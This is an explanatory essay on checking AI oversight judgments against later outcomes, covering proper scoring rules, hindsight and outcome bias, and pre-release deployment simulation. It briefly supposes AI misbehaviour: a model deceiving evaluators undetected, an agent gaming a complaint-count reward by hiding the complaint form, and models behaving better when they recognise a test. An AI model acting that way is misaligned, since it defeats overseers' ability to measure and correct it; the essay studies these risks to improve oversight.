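# Scoring AI Oversight Judgments Against Later Outcomes

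## What it means to check an oversight judgment against outcomes

An AI system that writes software, answers questions or carries out tasks usually works under oversight, which means that a person or another AI model reviews what the system has done or proposes to do and decides whether it is safe and helpful. The overseer nearly always has to decide before the consequences are visible. Checking the decision against outcomes means recording it, waiting for the consequences, and comparing the two. The comparison may show how good the overseer is, and may also provide data for improving the overseer or the AI system itself. Much of the theory comes from psychologists, who have long studied how doctors, weather forecasters and loan officers learn, or fail to learn, from the results of their judgments.

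### One approval, from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a model that can edit files and run programs as well as produce text, to maintain its payment software. Some card charges fail because the bank's server does not answer in time, so the agent writes a change that resends a charge if the server has not answered within ten seconds (the behavior). An engineer reads the change, sees that the tests pass and approves it, noting that she is 95% confident it will cause no trouble (the judgment). The shop then puts the change into service (the action).

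The outcome takes a few weeks to show. Sometimes the bank has received the first charge and only its reply was lost, so the second attempt charges the customer again. Over six weeks, 140 customers pay double. Someone at the shop connects the complaints with the change, looks up the approval and scores it as wrong. Because the engineer stated a probability, the score can be finer than right or wrong. A scoring rule (a formula that turns a probability and a result into a number) can penalise a wrong judgment made with 95% confidence more heavily than one made with 60%. The last step is correction. The shop repairs the code, and it can also improve later judgments, for instance by teaching reviewers to ask whether the bank will recognise a repeated request as a repeat.

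An *oversight judgment* is a verdict or probability that a person or model gives on whether an AI system's behavior is safe or helpful. The *overseer* is whoever gives the judgment, which here is the engineer but could be a panel, an evaluation team or a second model. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards, as far as it bears on safety or helpfulness. Here, 140 people lost money. The *measured outcome* is the record that stands in for the outcome, here the shop's count of complaints about double charges. The two can easily differ. If 60 of the 140 never read their card statements, the shop counts only 80 complaints, and a few of those 80 customers may have pressed the button twice themselves. Every score compares a judgment with a measured outcome, so errors in the record also affect the score.

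Approvals of this kind are now common. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, cites Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. It is much less clear how well such reviewers judge. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise agents, describes the existing research as either largely conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. In an artificial task, the experimenter can plant the error and therefore knows the answer, but no one knew the answer in the case of the shop's engineer.

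### Judging without an answer key

Some AI outputs can be checked against a known correct answer. A grader who has the solution to an arithmetic problem can mark the answer at once, without forecasting anything. Part of the payment change could be checked this way, because each test had a known correct result. But people write tests only for situations they anticipate, and nobody had anticipated a lost reply.

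Helpfulness and harmlessness mostly lack such an answer key because, as *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training models with simulated hindsight, states, they are not properties of the output alone. They also depend on what the user decides to do after reading the output and on what follows from that decision. The same sentence about a loan can help one reader and harm another. A rater who marks it "helpful" is therefore predicting how it will affect someone they don't know, usually without realizing it.

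Such predictions also shape the models, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method, human annotators see two candidate answers to the same query and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, to those choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and an advantage of 2 for answer 1 gives about 88%. Finally, the developers tune the language model to make high-reward answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that related methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, but depend just as much on the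 annotators. The basic procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether the preferred answer helped the user, so if annotators favor answers that only look helpful, the model learns to produce those.

### When practice makes a better judge

Whether overseers improve with experience depends partly on the task. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposed camps. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They argued for several years about when to trust a professional's intuition, and published the result in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed, particularly on two conditions for trusting such intuition.

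The environment must offer valid cues, which are signs that a person could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to later events or to the results of possible actions. A burning building probably shows such signs before it collapses. The public has almost no such cues to a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect them. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker has valid cues, since skilled betting improves a player's chances even though any single hand can go wrong.

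The person must also have had a chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and found a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

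Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible value, but the feeling persisted. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews a wider literature in which people who say they are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. So the engineer's 95% carries little weight until someone has compared many of her past estimates with what happened.

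Skill also varies across tasks within one profession. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and their examples include auditors who are good at handling accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. An engineer may be excellent at finding faults in an agent's code but not especially good at judging the agent's motives, if that term applies.

A model that learns to oversee from experience needs trustworthy outcomes as much as a human reviewer does. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between human and mechanical judgment, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8, and much of its advantage came from consistency. But Kahneman and Klein add that anyone who builds such a method needs a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and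 conditions that will not soon change.

### Kind and wicked environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in responses that are quite wrong.

Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, compared a weather forecaster with a physician in a busy emergency room. The forecaster predicts rain and learns the next day whether it rained. The physician sees how patients respond in the first hours but seldom learns more, because some go home and never return while others move to different departments. A forecast also has no effect on the weather, whereas a diagnosis leads to treatment, which changes the patient and so alters the evidence about whether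 the diagnosis was right. This second difference matters a good deal for oversight.

Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the infection himself. Taking one action can also hide what the alternatives would have led to. If the shop's engineer had rejected the payment change, she would never have learned whether it was dangerous.

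Most professional work seems to fall somewhere between the forecaster and the physician. Hogarth texted 24 managers at random moments over several working days to ask about the last decision they had made. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of the decisions, and about 35% of that feedback took a week or more to arrive. The sample was small, and he did not claim it was representative. He proposed that the emergency physician follow up a sample of patients rather than all of them.

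A later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, redefined the distinction by whether the setting where a person learns matches the setting where they apply the lesson. Fast feedback is therefore not enough. A reviewer who trains on planted bugs may get an instant and correct answer every time and still learn the wrong lesson if real agents make different mistakes. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, an engineer's essay that applies the idea to complex computer systems, Brooker (2019) argues that an operator's mistake can count as human error in a kind environment, but that people in a wicked one will always make errors because their experience does not include the relevant risks. An overseer's bad score may therefore result from the task rather than from the overseer.

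### Three tasks on the scale

Checking code that will soon run is a fairly kind learning environment. Many faults appear within minutes, the program either works or crashes, and a reviewer may see hundreds of cases in a year. But the double charges took weeks to surface, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since they predict temperature and rain better than hail.

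Advice to a user belongs in the middle or somewhat lower. People do act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But the consequences of a career change may take years to appear, and the adviser rarely hears of them. The user's reaction is available sooner but can be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to models with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour and tracked their mood before and after conversations over a month. Relationship-seeking models made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than relationship-avoiding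 ones, but this benefit shrank with repetition and brought no improvement in psychosocial health. An overseer who relied on mood after each chat would have preferred the relationship-seeking models without learning whether they improved wellbeing.

Judging whether a model would deceive its users or developers if it had something to gain is close to the wicked end. Evaluators have no long record of confirmed cases from which to learn the cues. The feedback is also misleading, because a model that deceives successfully leaves the same record as an honest one, so each month without a detected incident seems to confirm a verdict of "safe" for both. Brooker remarks that attackers in computer security actively try to make the environment wicked, and a deceptive model would be in the same position.

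### What an outcome can be used for

Once the shop has matched approvals with outcomes, it can do several things with them, and they make different demands on the data.

Checking judgments against outcomes can *measure the overseer*, as when the shop gathers a year of approvals and works out how often each reviewer was wrong. Delay matters little for this purpose, and the reviewers don't need to hear the results, since the shop could simply send payment changes to the person with the best record. The number of judgments matters more. Larrick and Feiler want expertise to mean superior performance that a person can reproduce, because outcomes nearly always contain luck, especially in small samples. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. It lists several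 things that can weaken a reviewer, including workload, incomplete information, badly placed approval gates and automation bias, the tendency to become passive when a machine is in charge.

It can also *teach the overseer*, which requires more detailed and timely feedback. An engineer who is told in December only that she misjudged 11 of 400 changes learns almost nothing she can use. She needs to know which changes she misjudged and what she overlooked in each, while she still remembers her reasoning. Kahneman and Klein's requirement that feedback be rapid and unequivocal therefore matters most for this use. Delay may matter less when the overseer is a model, since its developers can train it on thousands of old cases at once, provided those cases still resemble the new ones.

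Or the shop can use outcomes to *reward the model being overseen*, by feeding them into the agent's training. This makes errors in the measured outcome more dangerous. When the shop is grading its engineer, an uncounted victim makes her score slightly too generous. When it rewards the agent for a low number of complaints, training favors whatever lowers that number, including making the complaint form impossible for customers to find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers this problem in its RLHF chapter under reward over-optimisation and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A record good enough for ranking reviewers may therefore be unfit for training an agent.

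### Too late, too rare, too confounded

A sceptic can accept that this works tolerably for payment code and still argue that it fails where oversight matters most. For example, the consequences of judging a new model safe to entrust with wide powers may take years to appear. By then the developer will have replaced the model, and the evaluators will be judging systems unlike the one they passed. If the harm was irreversible, the score won't help the people who were harmed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* calls for checks before irreversible actions, when there is no outcome yet to score against. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and this also applies to the feedback these evaluators get.

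Serious harms are also rare. If one approval in ten thousand leads to disaster, an overseer who approves everything unread will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Kahneman and Klein class even predicting loan defaults as a low-validity task because few loans default. Banks at least have many loans to learn from. When a disaster does happen, it does not show whose judgment failed. The evaluators may have reasoned well and been unlucky, or a safeguard added later may have broken. A reckless approval may have caused no harm because an alert operator stepped in, and a refusal leaves no outcome to check it against.

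Attempts to ease one of these difficulties tend to make another worse. Waiting for more cases delays the answer further. Pooling cases across models and companies produces numbers sooner, but the circumstances differ so much that causes become harder to trace. Complaints and user ratings arrive quickly but often don't closely measure what people wanted to know. Overseers can easily score many small, quick, mostly harmless decisions. A good record on those would lead people to trust overseers on large decisions, where their judgment has never been tested against outcomes. The sceptic concludes that people would be safer knowing that nobody had checked the judgments than relying on such a record.

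## Grading past judgments once the outcome is known

Retrospective grading means scoring a recorded judgment once its outcome is known. Most of the work comes before then, because nobody can fairly score a judgment that the overseer recorded vaguely. We need a trustworthy record on small decisions before we can ask whether a good record carries over to large ones.

### From approval to score

The engineer at the online shop noted that she was 95% confident the payment change would cause no trouble. Nobody can score that note, because "trouble" could mean a customer paying twice, a slow checkout page or an irritated email from the bank. She needs to give the probability of a definite event, for instance a 5% chance that the change will make at least one customer pay twice for the same order within 60 days of launch.

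She also records her evidence, including the version of the code she read, the test results and a few lines on what worried her and what didn't. A later reviewer who finds only "approved, 95%" can't tell whether she considered a lost reply and dismissed it or never thought of it.

The question closes after 60 days, a period called the horizon. If the shop had closed it after three days, it would probably have filed the approval as correct, since the double charges weren't discovered for weeks. A two-year horizon would delay the lesson, and the shop will have changed its payment software many times by then, so any double charges could have other causes. The rule for deciding the outcome specifies which record to check and who checks it. For example, an accountant might compare the bank's settlement file with the shop's orders and count every order the software charged twice, including those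 where the customer never noticed. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a change the shop withdraws on day ten for an unrelated reason. A change the engineer rejects has no outcome to look up, so its entry stays blank.

The shop then saves a dated copy of the judgment and the rule where neither the engineer nor her manager can edit it. This record is more reliable than memory. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth around President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. On the eve of the trips, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower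 ones to events they believed had not. An engineer who tries in December to recall what she thought in October may make the same mistake without meaning to. The rule also needs to be fixed before the outcome is known, because people who already know about the double charges will have views on whether double charges should count.

If the engineer changes her mind on day 20, she adds a new dated judgment and leaves the old one unchanged. On day 60 the accountant applies the rule, preferably without seeing her probability, since someone who knows that a colleague was 95% sure may be tempted to interpret an ambiguous charge in that colleague's favor. The shop then applies a scoring rule and returns the score to the engineer with her original notes, so she can see what information she had at the time.

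### Scores that reward honesty

One widely used scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that meteorologists had argued about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the results:

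Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − x)²

Here N is the number of judgments, p is the stated probability of harm, and x is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Brier added the squared gaps for "harm" and "no harm", which doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) The engineer gave harm a probability of 5% and harm occurred, so her judgment scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. If she had been only 60% confident that the change was safe, giving harm a probability of 40%, it would have scored 0.36. If the change had turned out harmless, the 5% judgment would have scored 0.0025 and the 40% judgment 0.16.

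The logarithmic score, which Gneiting, a statistician, traces to work by Good in 1952, gives a penalty of −ln p when harm occurs and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. The engineer's penalty would be 3.00 for her 5%, or 0.92 if she had said 40%. The two scores differ most at the extremes. If an overseer gives harm a probability of 0.1% and it happens, the penalty is 0.998 under Brier's rule, barely more than the engineer's, but 6.91 under the logarithmic rule. If the overseer had said 0%, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, and no later judgments could make up for it. That severity may suit judgments about disasters, but it also means that one case the accountant wrongly records as harmful can ruin an otherwise excellent score.

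Both formulas are *proper scoring rules*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra are enough to show this. Suppose the engineer believes that the probability of harm is q but writes down p. She expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected penalty is

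q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects her uncertainty. The other part, (p − q)², is zero if she writes what she believes and positive otherwise. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the penalty is again lowest at p = q.

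Some natural-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the shop set the engineer's penalty to the distance between p and x, without squaring it. If she believes the probability of harm is 20%, her expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for writing 20%, but only 0.20 for writing 0%. Any overseer who puts the probability of harm below 50% would minimize their expected penalty by writing 0%, so the shop would lose the warnings it wanted.

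A proper scoring rule encourages reviewers to report the probabilities they believe only when their goal is a good average score. If an organization pays a bonus to whoever has the best score of the year, a reviewer in the middle of the ranking may be more likely to win it by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe.

### One thousand approvals

Suppose overseers approve 1,000 actions by an AI agent, and 20 of them cause harm. One overseer gives every action a 2% chance of causing harm. His squared error is 0.98² = 0.9604 on each of the 20 harmful actions and 0.02² = 0.0004 on each of the 980 harmless ones, for an average of 0.0196. His estimate matches the overall rate of harm exactly, but it doesn't help anyone choose which actions to check again.

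Another overseer assigns a 20% probability of harm to 50 of the actions, 10 of which cause harm. She assigns about 1.05% to the other 950, which contain the remaining 10 harms, so her probabilities match the rate of harm in both groups. Her squared errors add up to 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 8.0 for the 50 suspicious actions and about 9.9 for the other 950, for an average of about 0.0179 per action.

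Her score is only 0.0017 better than his, though her judgments are much more useful. If the developers had time to recheck 50 actions, they would find half of all the harms by using her list, but only one on average by choosing actions at random.

The two overseers' scores are close for several reasons. Harm is so rare that someone who says 2% every time already scores close to zero, and even perfect foresight would improve his score by only 0.0196. Nearly all the penalty comes from the 20 harmful actions, and she missed 10 of them, which account for about 9.8 of her total of 17.9. On the harms she did flag, her penalty is 3.2 lower than his, but the 40 flagged actions that turned out fine add 1.6 to her total. The logarithmic score separates the two somewhat more clearly, at about 0.098 for him and 0.081 for her, an improvement of 18% compared with 9% on the Brier score. Neither formula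 takes account of how bad a harm was, so a double charge of five dollars counts as much as a leak of every customer's card number.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that make such figures easier to read:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To find the *miscalibration*, which Murphy called reliability, the grader groups the judgments by stated probability, takes the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its cases that ended in harm, and averages these gaps over all the cases. The *resolution*, also Murphy's term, is the average squared gap between each group's share of harm and the overall share. It measures how well the overseer separates dangerous cases from safe ones, and is unrelated to resolving a forecast as true or false. The *base-rate uncertainty* is the overall share of cases that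 ended in harm multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. It depends on the cases rather than the overseer.

| What the overseer says about harm | Miscalibration | Resolution (Murphy's sense) | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 20% on 50 actions, 1.05% on the rest | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.0196 | 0.0179 |
| 60% on the same 50, 1.05% on the rest | 0.0080 | 0.0017 | 0.0196 | 0.0259 |
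| 0% every time | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

The overseer who says 60% picks out the same dangerous actions as the one who says 20%, but he scores worse than someone who approves everything unread and says 0%. A manager who looked only at the last column might wrongly dismiss him. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, explain that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. The developers could read each of his 60% warnings as 20%, and his score would drop from 0.0259 to 0.0179. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of correction to calculate miscalibration and resolution. Miscalibration is the amount by which the correction lowers his score (0.0259 − 0.0179), and resolution is the amount by which the corrected score is lower than the score for always giving the base rate (0.0196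 − 0.0179). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to proper scores in general and proves that a better-informed forecaster gains through the resolution term.

Splitting a score into reliability and resolution can mislead graders who have few cases. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that the parts, when calculated from a finite set of results, make the gains from recalibration look larger than they are. For example, if an overseer gives a slightly different probability to every action, each group contains a single action whose share of harm is either 0% or 100%, so her resolution comes out as perfect whatever probabilities she gave. Graders therefore need broad groups, and they should test any correction on cases they did not use to derive it.

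The base-rate term also matters when reviewers handle different work. If the shop sends its riskiest changes to its best engineer and 10% of them cause harm, her base-rate uncertainty is 0.09. She could be skilled and still score several times worse than a colleague who gives every routine change a 2% chance of harm. The shop should compare reviewers on the same changes, or at least compare each one with the base rate for the work they received. Because harm is rare, it is also hard to know whether 1,000 cases are enough to tell 0.0179 from 0.0196 with any confidence.

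### The grader who knows the ending

Applying a formula to a probability fixed in advance leaves little room for opinion. But someone still has to decide whether the change caused the double charges and whether the engineer reasoned well. If an old approval has no recorded probability, someone may also try to reconstruct how risky it looked at the time. Whoever makes these judgments usually already knows what happened.

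Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of them received a false ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

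Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose, which is a problem for oversight because harm is usually the unlikely outcome.

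The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one set of students, those who had read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In the same way, the line of code that resends a charge will stand out to a grader who knows about the double charges, though it was one line among many when the engineer read it.

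Raising the probability of an outcome after being told it happened isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff grants that someone who had seen four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, could reasonably raise an estimate of 50% after another Gurkha victory. His next experiments left little room for this justification. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known the ending, and the probabilities they gave the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher on average. Another 94 students estimated what other students had answered without knowing the ending, and the increase was 8.7 points. A manager who asks whether an engineer should have seen a problem coming is making a similar judgment.

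Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *FORRT's Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a clear average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two, by Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), as failures. The size of the bias in any particular group of graders is therefore uncertain, so an organisation would do better to measure it than to assume 10 points.

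Courts also have to judge in hindsight. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein (2016) argues in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* that the court expected them to have known more than they did. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists. The case is weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody can repeat the trial with judges who don't know about the earthquake.

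### The same decision with better luck

Hindsight bias makes the harm seem more predictable than it was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether the result would distort people's verdicts even when they knew the exact probabilities. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, though 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

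Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions with good results 0.70 points higher than those with bad results. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment may well have understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

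Another of their experiments shows how the bias can put the wrong person in charge. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In both versions the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck, but in one the first draw won and in the other it lost. The classmate who switched after losing made the better decision, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck contains fewer red ones. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. A company could make the same error by giving more authority to reviewers whose approvals happened to turn out well.

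In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) tested the heart operation scenario again with a much larger sample. They preregistered their main analyses and recruited 707 people online, keeping 692 after exclusions. Each person saw only one version. Physicians who chose the operation were rated 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the choice, the difference was 0.77. The researchers caution that using a single scenario may have produced an unusually large effect. Every participant also learned the outcome, so they couldn't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

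Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought that results should not count. The online participants mostly disagreed, with an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant results should "definitely" count, and only 44 of them leaned the students' way. Even those 44 showed the bias, at 0.64 standard deviations, which is relevant to anyone who writes instructions for graders.

Knowing the outcome also influences professional graders. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings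 fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

These reviewers resemble an AI evaluation team more closely than students do, because they were judging work in their own field. But the outcome may influence answers to a specific question about what to do less than answers to a general one about whether the care was appropriate. In a survey of community physicians about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether they said the patient should have seen a specialist, while changing the patient's symptoms had a large effect.

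### Separating the reasoning from the result

Baron and Hershey accept that a grader who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as some evidence that there were warnings. This is another reason for the shop to record the engineer's evidence at the time, since a grader with more of it has less to guess from the result. Baron and Hershey add that results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An overseer who writes her own file may have such a motive, so the shop should save the code and test results automatically rather than rely on her account of them.

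The most direct remedy is to give the file to a grader who does not know the result. A second engineer would read the payment change, the tests and the notes, and judge how well the first engineer reasoned. But if the shop sends out only the approvals that went wrong, the grader can infer the result from receiving the file. Baron and Hershey observe that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. The shop would have to mix in many approvals that caused no harm, and pay people to review them. In a small company, it may also be impossible to find an engineer who hasn't heard about the 140 double charges.

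Blind graders can still disagree. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the anesthesiologists behind the twin cases. In a related study, pairs of reviewers independently examined the same insurance claims. Their agreement about the quality of care was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary. Cheney thought the profession needed written practice guidelines, though he recognised they would be expensive to create. For code review, a guideline might require reviewers to check what happens if a payment request arrives twice.

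A model that grades files has some advantages. An organization can withhold the outcome from it completely, provided the incident does not appear in its training data. The organization can also easily run Caplan's test on the model by attaching a good outcome to some copies of a file and a bad outcome to others, then comparing the grades. Any difference is a rough measure of how much the outcome sways the model on that kind of case.

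Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck. An engineer with sound judgment will sometimes approve a change that fails, but over hundreds of approvals her failure rate should be close to what she predicted. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that pushes every mark in the same direction. If graders judge the reasoning more harshly whenever harm followed, the average of a thousand marks will still include that bias. An average also doesn't show the engineer what she overlooked in the payment change.

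For that she needs separate marks for the reasoning and the result. The result mark is her 0.9025. The reasoning mark depends on whether she used the information she had. The order in which the grader gives the marks matters more than having a separate box for each. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students who already knew the result rated the quality of a physician's decision and, separately, the physician's general competence. The result influenced both ratings, and students who showed more bias in one tended to show more in the other. The grader should therefore record a final reasoning mark before seeing the result. The grader can then add a dated comment on anything the result revealed, without changing the mark.

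Where blind grading is impossible, other measures may help a little. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what people knew when they made a decision before giving them feedback on it. Sezer and colleagues (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a verdict. But Fischhoff's students failed when he told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, so telling graders to be fair is unlikely to be enough.

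Differences between the separate marks can also be useful. Suppose the shop gives the payment change to five engineers who have not heard about the double charges, and four of them approve it for the same reasons as their colleague. Her score stays at 0.9025, but the five reviews suggest that the shop's usual way of reading code misses this kind of fault. Replacing her would achieve very little, but adding a question about repeated requests to the review checklist might prevent the next case.

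## Comparing safety predictions with behavior after release

The shop's engineer judged one change to one program, but a company about to release a language model has to judge millions of replies that the model has not written yet. Developers usually test the model on questions that they wrote themselves or chose because earlier models handled them badly. The results don't give a rate of misbehavior that anyone can check after release, because a model that fails these tests may still misbehave very rarely with ordinary users, and one that passes may misbehave in ways nobody thought to test.

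OpenAI has tried to produce such a rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. Researchers replay real conversations using the unreleased model, count how often it misbehaves, and repeat the count after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI plans to release GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after each chosen message, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. They stop at one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

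An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add the ones that matter to their list and freeze a grader for each. A grader is a set of instructions that another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses to decide whether a reply shows one kind of misbehavior. The researchers freeze the graders for the same reason the shop uses a fixed rule for counting double charges.

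The researchers' forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. If it flags 40 of 100,000 replies, they predict 40 per 100,000 after release. Once GPT-5.4 is out, they run the same grader on its real conversations. They check whether each rate rose or fell as predicted and how far off the forecast was. They also audit the real replies for anything the first audit missed.

Models also have trouble recognizing these replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the research, it labeled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test,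 which could make it look safer than it is.

### Which way the rates moved

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not apply to them. The researchers forecast 20 categories for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, and tested the method retrospectively on the earlier releases. Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

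They compared the simulation with two forecasts that take less work. One uses "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports. The other predicts that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

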